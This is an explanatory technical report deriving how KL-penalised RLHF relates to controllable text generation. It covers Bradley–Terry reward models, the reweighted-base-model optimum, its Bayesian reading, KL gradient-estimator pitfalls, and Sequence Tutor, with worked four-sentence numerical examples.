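# Controllable Text Generation and KL-Regularised RLHF: How the Two Objectives Are Related

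## Controlled text generation and learning from human feedback

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model produce text with a chosen property, such as a positive tone or a given topic, without making the text worse in other ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. RLHF came out of work on video games and simulated robots, while controllable generation came out of natural language processing. Both start from a pretrained model that already produces fluent text and push it towards text that scores well on some measure. In both, the text deteriorates if nothing keeps the model close to the pretrained one. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang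 et al., 2024) counts RLHF among the methods of control.

### Language models as distributions over texts

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce. It builds that probability out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for each candidate next token, and the probability of a whole text x is the product of these:

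π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

To generate text, a program follows the same chain forwards. It draws the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, computes the probabilities for the next position, and repeats until the text ends. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) ignore the individual steps and treat a language model as one distribution over complete texts, which is enough for most of this report. When there is a prompt, every probability is conditional on it, but the formulas below leave it out.

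Pretraining raises the log-probability that a language model assigns to the documents in a large body of text. The resulting model imitates that text well, but this may not be what a user wants. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this an objective mismatch in *RLHF Deciphered*. They give the example of a user who wants a funny reply. Training directly for that goal would require a formula for funniness, which nobody has.

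Below, π₀ is the base model, meaning the pretrained model before any control or RLHF, and π is the policy, meaning the model being trained or steered. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that for a language model, the action is the next token and the situation is the text so far. They also note that the number of possible actions is unusually large. Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its policy chooses among 32,000 actions at every step.

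### Three older routes to control

Researchers have tried to control many different properties of text, called attributes. *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov, 2020) lists politeness, sentiment, formality, the age of the supposed writer, the keywords a text must contain and the order of events in a plot. Liang and colleagues also require the text to stay fluent, helpful and varied. Their example of a failure is "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", a reply that is on topic for a gardener but ungrammatical.

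Controllable text generation aims to sample from p(x | a), the distribution of texts x given that they have attribute a. One way to do this is to train a model to learn that distribution directly. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, putting a control code before each sequence to mark its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a forum for horror stories. The user supplies the code at generation time. After the opening "A knife", the Horror code leads to a scene with screams and a spider, and the Reviews code leads to "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." A further code sets the review's star rating.

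The drawbacks are that someone has to choose the codes before training begins and that the training run is large. Liang and colleagues also describe a statistical problem. If the positive texts in the training data are mostly about science and the negative ones mostly about finance, a model that fits p(x | a) correctly will write mostly about science when given the code for positive sentiment, even though the user asked only for the sentiment.

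A cheaper route leaves the base model alone and intervenes during decoding, that is, while a program draws the tokens. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, start from Bayes' rule:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The base model supplies p(x). The other factor, the probability that a given text has the attribute, needs only a classifier, which can be as small as a list of topic words or a single layer with about 1,000 parameters per attribute. The GPT-2 model (an OpenAI language model) that it steers has 345 million parameters. When Dathathri and colleagues steered with the classifier alone, the text soon drifted into unrealistic strings that the classifier scored highly, so they added terms that pull each step back towards the unmodified model.

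The remaining route, which leads to RLHF, is fine-tuning on a reward. A reward r(x) is a number assigned to a finished text x. To control an attribute, the natural choice is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not, though a classifier's score also works. Earlier work computed rewards by rule. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) mentions BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with a reference translation or summary, and rewards taken from music theory. Training then changes the model's weights so that texts with a high reward become more probable. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this directly, because tokens are discrete and the reward does not vary smoothly with the choice of token. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives this as the reason for using reinforcement learning. The algorithm samples texts, scores them, and raises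 the probability of those that scored well.

It is less clear how these methods compare in practice than their papers suggest. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran twelve systems on the same test sets with the same measures, and most performed worse than their developers had first reported. Part of the difficulty is that three earlier papers on sentiment control each judged success with a different classifier on a different test set, so their figures don't show which method is best. Lorandi and Belz average three classifiers instead. They also include the newer method of prompting an instruction-following model for the property, although their two examples, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B, are now old. An attribute score is only as good as the classifier that produces it, and RLHF has the same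 weakness, with a model of human preferences in place of the classifier.

### RLHF in three steps

People can often recognise a good result without being able to write down a rule for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based a training method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. About an hour of their answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper from OpenAI, extended it to general instructions.

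Learning from human feedback begins with people comparing responses. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had found early on that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. Comparisons are still expensive to collect. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which gathers new ones during training.

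The next step turns the comparisons into a reward. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and gives the probability that a person prefers text x₁ to text x₂:

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = exp(r(x₁)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + exp(r(x₂))] = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference in reward matters. With equal rewards the probability is 50%, with a difference of 1 it is 73%, with a difference of 3 it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points predicts how often the stronger player wins. The reward model is a neural network, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of

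−log σ(r(preferred text) − r(rejected text))

over the collected pairs, which is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible. Adding 5 to every reward would leave this loss unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. InstructGPT's developers fixed it by giving the human-written demonstrations an average reward of 0.

The formula assumes that a single number per text can explain people's choices. This fails if preferences are circular, for example if most people prefer x₁ to x₂, x₂ to x₃, and x₃ to x₁, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limit and develops a more general model of preferences. The formula also implies that people almost never choose the worse text when the other is far better. Christiano and colleagues doubted this, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.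 The reward is therefore an estimate based on a simplified model of the people who supplied the data, even before any fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning comes last. The policy begins as a copy of the base model, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts it to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here E[r(x)] is the average reward of texts drawn from the policy, and KL(π‖π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the base model π₀. The positive weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. The reward dominates when β is small, but as β grows the policy stays closer to π₀. In InstructGPT, π₀ was a version of GPT-3 already fine-tuned on demonstrations that the contractors wrote, rather than the raw pretrained model.

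Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy within the range of texts where the reward model's scores are meaningful, and it preserves variety. In their sentiment task, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, because the human labellers judged style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls the danger outside the reward model's reliable range over-optimisation, which means raising a learned reward so far that the quality it stands for falls. Many alternatives to the penalty have appeared and fallen out of use, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls a KL term against a reference model the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

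### Entropy, KL divergence and a four-sentence example

A toy case makes these quantities concrete. Suppose a base model can produce only four sentences, and the wanted attribute is praise.

| Sentence | Base probability π₀ | Reward r |
|---|---|---|
| A: The soup was cold. | 0.50 | 0 |
| B: The soup came late. | 0.30 | 0 |
| C: The soup was good. | 0.15 | 1 |
| D: The soup was a joy. | 0.05 | 1 |

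Left to itself, the base model produces praise 20% of the time.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −E[log π(x)]

The expectation is over texts drawn from π, and log is the natural logarithm. A policy that always produces the same sentence has entropy 0, and one that gives each of the four sentences probability 0.25 has entropy 1.39, the maximum for four outcomes. The base model's entropy is 1.14, fairly close to the maximum.

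The KL divergence compares two distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = E[log P(x) − log Q(x)], with x drawn from P

The KL divergence of the policy from the base model is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is easy to estimate during training by sampling many texts from the policy, subtracting each text's log-probability under the base model from its log-probability under the policy, and averaging the differences.

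KL divergence, often called a "KL distance", depends on the order of its arguments because it averages over samples from the first distribution only. For the policy that gives each sentence probability 0.25, the divergence from the base model, KL(π‖π₀), is 0.31, while KL(π₀‖π) is 0.24. The gap is far larger for a policy that gives C and D probability 0.5 each and never produces A or B. Its KL(π‖π₀) is 1.75, but its KL(π₀‖π) is infinite, because A and B make up four fifths of the base model's samples. As Lambert explains, KL(π‖π₀) heavily penalises a policy that gives high probability to texts that are improbable under the base model, while KL(π₀‖π) heavily penalises one that gives low probability to texts that are probable under the base model. RLHF uses KL(π‖π₀), so the penalty for dropping A and B altogether is finite.

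Splitting the logarithms in the definition gives an identity that much of the comparison between control and RLHF depends on. With all expectations under π,

KL(π‖π₀) = −E[log π₀(x)] − H(π)

The term −E[log π₀(x)] is large when the policy produces texts that are rare under the base model. Subtracting H(π) makes the divergence smaller for a policy that spreads its probability over many texts. A KL penalty therefore favours both texts that are likely under the base model and variety.

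Without the KL penalty, training maximises expected reward alone. In the example, this is π(C) + π(D), which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever A and B have probability 0. A policy can achieve this by always producing C, always producing D, or mixing the two. The base model gave C three times the probability of D, but neither this ratio nor the variety of the outputs affects the expected reward. The algorithm and its starting point determine which of these policies training reaches. The problem is worse with a learned reward, because exact ties are rare. If D scored 1.01 and C scored 1, the only optimal policy would always produce D, which has a probability of only 5% under the base model.

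Korbak and colleagues call this outcome distribution collapse, and cite repetitive or less fluent text after reward training in translation, story generation, dialogue and code. They argue that it doesn't depend on errors in the reward. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly and the algorithm explored every text, the optimal policy would still generate only the single best text, or a few tied ones. They concede that there is a case for generating only the best text, as when a person asks for a translation, but reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often of poor quality.

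The penalty breaks the tie. These three policies all earn the full reward:

| Policy | Expected reward | −E[log π₀] | Entropy H(π) | KL(π‖π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always C | 1 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |
| always D | 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| C and D, half each | 1 | 2.45 | 0.69 | 1.75 |

Always producing C would be the best option on likelihood alone. With the entropy term, the even mixture scores higher, even though half of its output is the rare sentence D. An uneven mixture scores higher still, and solving the penalised objective gives the exact proportions.

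## Why a KL penalty amounts to reweighting the base model

The penalised objective, E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀), has an exact solution, which multiplies the base model's probability of each text by exp(r(x)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. High-reward texts gain probability at the expense of low-reward ones, and texts with equal rewards keep their old proportions. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this solution in 2019 without deriving it. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved it and showed exactly how far every other policy falls short. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, from the same year, Korbak and colleagues interpreted the solution as an application of Bayes' rule and concluded that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models.

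### The derivation

The proof needs little more than the definition of the KL divergence. All expectations are over texts x drawn from the policy π. Written out, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · E[log π(x) − log π₀(x)]

Taking the factor −β outside the expectation gives

J(π) = −β · E[log π(x) − log π₀(x) − r(x)/β]

Because r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), the last two terms combine into one logarithm:

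J(π) = −β · E[log π(x) − log(π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β))]

The product π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) is a positive number for every text the base model can produce, but these numbers don't generally add up to 1. Their sum over all texts is the normalising constant Z, and dividing by it yields a proper distribution, the target distribution p*:

Z = Σ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

p*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The combined logarithm therefore equals log p*(x) + log Z. Since log Z is the same for every text, it comes out of the expectation, and what remains inside is a KL divergence:

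J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖p*)

Only the second term depends on the policy. It is 0 if π equals p* and otherwise lowers J by β · KL(π‖p*), so the maximum of J is β · log Z, and only p* attains it. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising KL(π‖p*), which is a reverse-KL fit of the policy to the target. The KL penalty is a different divergence, which compares the policy with the base model.

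The theorem of Korbak and colleagues has two parts, because a neural network cannot represent every distribution. If π may be any distribution, the optimum is p*. If π must come from a restricted family, such as the distributions one network can produce with different weights, the optimum is the member of that family with the smallest KL(π‖p*).

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over all possible texts, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ texts of 20 tokens. Training doesn't need the value of Z, because a constant doesn't affect which policy is best. But it is hard to draw texts directly from p*, because the formula gives each text's probability only up to the unknown factor Z. When the model is given prompts, each prompt has its own target distribution and its own Z.

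The unknown factor also disappears from the ratio of two probabilities:

p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = [π₀(x₁) / π₀(x₂)] · exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β)

The target distribution depends only on differences in reward, so the arbitrary zero point of a learned reward has no effect on it. The scale of the reward does matter, because multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the target as dividing β by 10. If a paper reports β without the scale of the reward, readers can't tell much about how far the target lies from the base model. Korbak and colleagues make a related point when they call β a parameter "without a clear meaning", since developers tune it and the target distribution is whatever results.

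### From the base model to the highest reward

In the four-sentence example, the complaints A and B have reward 0, and the praise sentences C and D have reward 1. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is 1 for the complaints and e² ≈ 7.39 for the praise. The products are 0.50, 0.30, 1.11 and 0.37, their sum Z is 2.28, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.22, 0.13, 0.49 and 0.16. The share of praise rises from 20% to 65%. Other values of β give other targets:

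| β | A | B | C | D | Share of praise | KL(p*‖π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 29% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 93% | 1.27 |
| close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 100% | 1.61 |

As β goes to infinity, every factor exp(r/β) approaches 1 and the target approaches the base model. As β goes to 0, the factor for the highest reward outgrows all the others, and the target approaches the base model restricted to its highest-scoring texts. C is three times as probable as D at every positive β, so the best policy among those that produce only praise mixes C and D in the ratio 3 to 1. If β is exactly 0, all mixtures of C and D tie again.

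At β = 0.5, the target scores higher than the policies that produce only praise, even though 35% of its outputs are complaints. Its score is J = β · log Z = 0.41, while the 3-to-1 mixture scores 0.195 and always producing C scores 0.05. The untouched base model scores 0.2, slightly more than the mixture, because it earns some reward and incurs no penalty. A developer who wants praise every time has to choose a much smaller β or a different reward.

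A slightly higher reward also no longer guarantees a higher probability. If D scored 1.01 instead of 1, it would become more probable than C only when β fell below about 0.009, because the base model gives D a third of C's probability.

### The base model as prior, the reward as evidence

Bayes' rule updates a prior distribution using evidence. The result, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence under each possibility. The formula for p* has this form, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) in place of the probability of the evidence.

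To make the match exact, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O that stands for optimality, and set P(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)). A probability can't exceed 1, so they require the reward to be 0 or less, and they take β = 1. Neither assumption costs much. Subtracting a constant from a bounded reward leaves the target unchanged, and dividing the reward by β beforehand absorbs the weight. Bayes' rule then gives

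P(x | O = 1) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)) / P(O = 1)

which is p*. The normalising constant acquires a meaning as well: Z is the probability that a text drawn from the base model meets the condition. If exp(r(x)) is the probability that x is inoffensive, Z is the base model's average rate of inoffensive text.

The objective has a counterpart in Bayesian statistics too. Variational inference approximates a posterior that is too hard to compute by searching a manageable family of distributions for the closest member. It does so by raising a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence, here

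log P(O = 1) ≥ E[r(x)] − KL(π‖π₀)

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective with β = 1, and the gap between the two sides is KL(π‖p*).

Conditioning on an attribute a is a special case. Choose the reward

r(x) = β · log P(a | x)

and the factor exp(r(x)/β) is simply P(a | x). The target becomes π₀(x) · P(a | x) / P(a), which by Bayes' rule is p(x | a), the distribution that controllable text generation aims to sample from. For this reward, the optimum of the RLHF objective is the distribution that Dathathri and colleagues were steering towards.

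Dropping the logarithm from that reward changes the result considerably. Suppose a classifier gives C and D a 0.9 probability of being praise, and A and B 0.1. Conditioning by Bayes' rule raises the share of praise from 20% to 69%. Using the classifier's probabilities as the reward, with β = 1, raises it only to 36%. A reward of 1 for praise and 0 for complaints isn't exact conditioning either. When the attribute is certain, log P(a | x) is 0 for praise and minus infinity for a complaint, so complaints get zero probability for any β. The 0-or-1 reward at β = 0.5 corresponds to weaker evidence, such as the judgement of an unreliable reader who is 7.4 times as likely to call a text praise when it is praise as when it isn't.

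A reward learned from comparisons comes with no such condition. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(r(x₁) − r(x₂)) is the odds that a person prefers x₁ to x₂. With β = 1, the target multiplies the base model's odds by these preference odds. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the preference odds, as if ten independent judgements had all agreed. On this reading, a small β gives the reward model far more weight as evidence than the comparisons behind it would justify.

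In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss when a fine-tuned model behaves like the base model conditioned on some observation. A reward for having a cat in a camera image corresponds to a clear condition. A reward for how beautiful people find the image doesn't, because training might produce pictures of a more beautiful world or whatever flatters the particular rater. They suggest asking people for the probability that an output has a yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Where that is impossible, they favour a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update.

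Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of the Bayesian reading as separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. A fine-tuned model can perform poorly because p* was the wrong target or because training did not get close to p*, and these problems have different remedies. The separation also makes it easier to compare fine-tuning with decoding-time control. Fine-tuning fits a model to the target, while decoding methods try to sample from it, in the simplest case by discarding unacceptable texts and drawing again.

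In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls RLHF a special case of distribution matching, which he describes as "strictly more general". Distribution matching means first writing down a target distribution and then fitting a model to it. His claim is true of the usual procedures but less so of the mathematics, because the theorem also works in reverse. For any distribution p that gives probability only to texts the base model can produce, setting the reward to β · log(p(x)/π₀(x)) makes p the target. But RLHF lacks a way to find such a reward when the requirement concerns a whole distribution, for example that half of all generated biographies should be about women, because a person judging one biography at a time can't supply it.

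### The gradient of the penalty

Training approaches the target by following a gradient, and the KL penalty raises a complication there. Policy-gradient algorithms rest on the identity

∇E[R(x)] = E[R(x) · ∇log π(x)]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's weights. It allows a program to estimate the gradient by sampling texts and weighting the change in each one's log-probability by its reward. The identity assumes that R itself doesn't depend on the weights, but the penalised reward does:

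R(x) = r(x) − β · log(π(x)/π₀(x))

The product rule therefore adds a term, E[∇R(x)]. Korbak and colleagues show that it vanishes:

E[∇R(x)] = −β · Σ π(x) · ∇log π(x) = −β · Σ ∇π(x) = −β · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0. If two texts have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a small amount ε moves from the second to the first, their log-probabilities change by ε/0.8 and −ε/0.2. The average of these changes, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is ε − ε = 0. A program can therefore compute the penalty for each sampled text, treat it as a fixed number, subtract it from the reward and run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, as RLHF with PPO does.

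Many newer programs instead put an estimate of the KL divergence directly into the loss and leave the differentiation to software. GRPO, an algorithm that became popular for training models on mathematics and code, does this. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this generally produces the wrong gradient. The software differentiates the formula for the sampled texts but leaves out the effect of the weights on which texts are sampled. For the plain estimate, log(π(x)/π₀(x)), only the term that averages to 0 remains, so the penalty adds noise to training and does nothing to hold the policy near the base model.

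GRPO uses a modified estimate, log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + π₀(x)/π(x) − 1. The added part averages to 0, so the estimate is still correct on average, and it usually fluctuates less. Differentiating it gives the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), with the two distributions in the opposite order. This does restrain the policy, though Tang and Munos call the effect "completely incidental", because it comes entirely from a correction that was there to reduce noise. For whole texts, the optimum becomes

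p(x) = β · π₀(x) / (λ − r(x))

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the four-sentence example at β = 0.5, this gives 65% praise, almost exactly as p* does. At β = 0.1 the two come apart: p* has 0.02% complaints, and the other optimum has nearly 8%. In small numerical experiments, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with the modified estimate converges to this second distribution instead of p*. They also found an oddity. Half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but differentiating it yields the correct gradient.

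Language models raise a further problem because they generate one token at a time. An early token affects which tokens come later, and so how far later choices diverge from the base model's. A loss that sums a separate penalty for each token leaves out this effect, so even a correct gradient at every token gives only part of the gradient for the whole text.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how much these errors matter. They trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems, using four versions of the penalty and several values of β. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer.

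| Estimate | Added to | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-ratio | reward | correct | stable |
| log-ratio | loss | zero | unstable in several runs |
| modified | reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| modified | loss | that of KL(π₀‖π), token by token | stable |

The algebra may explain the collapse in the third row. When the modified estimate is used as a fixed number in the reward, its added part no longer cancels. It contributes the gradient of KL(π₀‖π) with a minus sign, so the penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near the base model, partly pushes it away. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to this version's high bias and variance.

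Of the two stable versions, the one with the log-ratio in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its accuracy with Qwen was on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. With Llama, the differences were 16% and 4%. These results are for questions with checkable answers, where accuracy rose as β fell, and they don't directly measure how well each version protects a learned preference reward. They do mean that two programs with the same β and the same objective on paper can have different target distributions.

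The derivation above also assumes that the sampled texts come from the current policy. Large training runs often save time by using samples from a slightly older copy of the policy, and then none of the four versions has a correct gradient. Shah and colleagues found that training with the same two versions was stable in that setting, including in cases where training without a penalty was unstable.

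### Is it still reinforcement learning?

Korbak and colleagues go beyond the equivalence and state in their published abstract that reinforcement learning is "not an adequate formal framework" for problems such as fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term leads to collapse, while minimising a divergence works well without reinforcement learning. Their examples of the latter are ordinary supervised training and generative distributional control, a method that fits the policy by minimising KL(p*‖π). They infer that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence. On their view, it counts as reinforcement learning only because it uses an unusual reward that contains the policy's own probabilities.

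Korbak and colleagues base their derivation on control as inference, a framework that describes decision-making as Bayesian inference about which actions are optimal. They acknowledge that this framework, in its usual form, is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy or KL term, so the derivation can't show that one description is right and the other wrong. Reinforcement learning also used KL terms long before RLHF. KL-control dates from the 2000s, and Tang and Munos describe KL divergence as a long-standing regulariser in the field. The argument does succeed against the narrower view that fine-tuning should maximise a fixed reward and nothing else.

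Experiments also weaken the claim that reinforcement learning without a penalty must degenerate. Lambert reviews experiments in which training on the model's own samples kept it closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning did, even without an explicit penalty. Each update uses texts that the model already produces with some frequency, so training tends to reach a nearby solution among the many that earn a high reward. In one set of these experiments, the divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted how much the model forgot of its old tasks, with R² = 0.96. Forgetting is different from losing variety, however. The optimum without a penalty is still degenerate, but a training run may end long before reaching it.

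Korbak and colleagues also improved distribution matching by borrowing a noise-reduction technique from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also covers cases that the theorem does not. The theorem assumes that the model writes the whole text, but in a conversation the user writes part of it, and when a model queries a search engine, part of the text comes from the search engine. Reweighting whole exchanges by reward would make favourable replies from the user more probable, which no policy can do. Such cases require a distinction between the agent's actions and the environment's responses, which reinforcement learning has always made. The Bayesian view is more useful for stating which distribution a developer wants than for replacing reinforcement learning.

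### Where training and the optimum part ways

At the optimum, every text has the same penalised reward. In the four-sentence example at β = 0.5, it is 0.41 for each sentence. The KL term raises the reward for A, which has become rarer than under the base model, and lowers it for C, which has become more common. Since no text has a higher penalised reward than another, the gradient is 0.

The gradient can also be close to 0 far from the optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves an upper bound on the size of the gradient for the KL-penalised objective, and this bound falls as the variance of the penalised reward among the policy's samples falls. A policy that almost always produces A has a poor score of about −0.35, but training can hardly improve it because nearly all its samples are identical, which makes the gradient close to 0. A reward model that gives similar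 scores to everything the policy currently writes has the same effect, even if it ranks the texts correctly.

A different test comes from changing the route while keeping the destination. Some developers periodically replace the base model in the penalty with the current policy and carry on training. If each round reached its optimum, the effect would be easy to calculate, because every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(x)/β) once more. After k rounds, the target is

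π₀(x) · exp(k · r(x)/β) / Z

which is the target for a single round with weight β/k. Two rounds at β = 1 would take the share of praise from 20% to 40% and then to 65%, the same as one round at β = 0.5. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two procedures in experiments. The reward model's scores matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets than with the smaller β. The two policies must therefore have differed in ways that the shared optimum can't explain, and the explanation offered there turns to the dynamics of training.

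Korbak and colleagues list one regularity that their account had not explained, which is that the expected reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π₀). The target formula partly explains this. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model, then for a large β the target's expected reward exceeds the base model's by about σ²/β, and its divergence from the base model is about σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives a gain of about σ · √(2 · KL), a square-root law. But this calculation compares optima for different values of β, while a training run follows one path with β usually fixed, so it doesn't show why the intermediate policies should obey the same law.

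Hubinger and colleagues point to fine-tuned models' loss of variety as a sign that training doesn't reach the theoretical limit. They also note that developers often stop training once the policy has moved a certain distance from the base model, instead of relying on the penalty. Stopping early keeps the policy near the base model, but the theorem doesn't imply that the resulting policy resembles p*.

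Even at the optimum, reweighting can't create a text that the base model excludes. If π₀(x) = 0, then p*(x) = 0, however high the reward. Real language models rarely assign a probability of exactly 0, so in practice the restriction is a matter of degree. Suppose the example had a fifth sentence with a base probability of one in a billion and a reward of 2. Its probability under the target would be about one in 40 million at β = 0.5, but 71% at β = 0.05. Whether that is good depends on whether the reward is accurate, since the sentence could be an excellent line that the base model almost never writes or nonsense that the reward model overrates. Either way, training by sampling would be unlikely to find it, because a policy that starts from the base model would need about a billion attempts to produce it once.

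## A likelihood bonus compared with a KL penalty: Sequence Tutor

The KL penalty favours texts that are probable under the base model, and it also favours variety. A simpler objective keeps only the first of these effects, by adding a multiple of the base model's log-probability to the reward of each text:

E[r(x) + β · log π₀(x)]

The added term is called a likelihood bonus here. Splitting the KL divergence into its two parts shows how the objectives are related:

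E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = E[r(x) + β · log π₀(x)] + β · H(π)

The likelihood-bonus and KL-penalty objectives differ only by β times the entropy of the policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) derived training algorithms from both objectives and compared them on a melody generator, two years before Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned language models on human preferences.

### What the entropy term changes

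Without the entropy term, the objective is the average of a fixed score, r(x) + β · log π₀(x). An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the best policy always produces the text with the highest score. In the four-sentence example at β = 0.5, that text is C:

| Sentence | r + β · log π₀ | Optimum with likelihood bonus | Optimum with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The soup was cold. | −0.35 | 0 | 0.22 |
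| B: The soup came late. | −0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| C: The soup was good. | 0.05 | 1 | 0.49 |
| D: The soup was a joy. | −0.50 | 0 | 0.16 |

The likelihood bonus breaks the tie between C and D that the reward alone leaves, but it does this by dropping D altogether, whereas the KL penalty keeps all four sentences.

The target distribution p* is the base model reweighted by exp(r(x)/β). The score equals β log p*(x) plus a constant, so the score and p* rank texts in the same order. The optimum with a likelihood bonus is therefore the single most probable text under p*, while the optimum with a KL penalty is p* itself.

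The two objectives also respond differently to β. With the likelihood bonus, C scores higher than A only while β is below about 0.83. Above that, the policy produces "The soup was cold." every time, and the share of praise drops from 100% to 0%. In general, a large β with this objective leads to the base model's most probable text, which may be nothing like its typical output. With the KL penalty, the share of praise falls gradually towards the base model's 20% as β increases and the policy returns to the base model.

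### Three algorithms

Jaques and colleagues worked with a pretrained recurrent neural network that generates a sequence one token at a time. In their algorithms, one copy of the network learns a value for every possible next token a, given the sequence s so far, and a frozen copy supplies log π₀(a | s).

The simplest algorithm is Q-learning with the log-probability added to the reward. Its values satisfy

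Q(s, a) = r(s, a)/β + log π₀(a | s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the sequence after adding a, the maximum is over the tokens that could follow, and the discount γ, a number up to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. (*Sequence Tutor* writes c for β.) The best policy takes the token with the highest Q at each step, so it is deterministic.

The second algorithm, Ψ-learning, comes from the KL-penalised objective:

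Ψ(s, a) = r(s, a)/β + log π₀(a | s) + γ · log Σ exp(Ψ(s′, a′))

Its policy samples each token with probability proportional to exp(Ψ(s, a)). The formula for Ψ is the same as the one for Q, except that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. If two possible next tokens both have the value 1, the maximum is 1, but the logarithm of the sum is 1.69. The extra 0.69 is log 2, the entropy of an even choice between two options. A sequence therefore has a higher value when it leaves several good continuations open.

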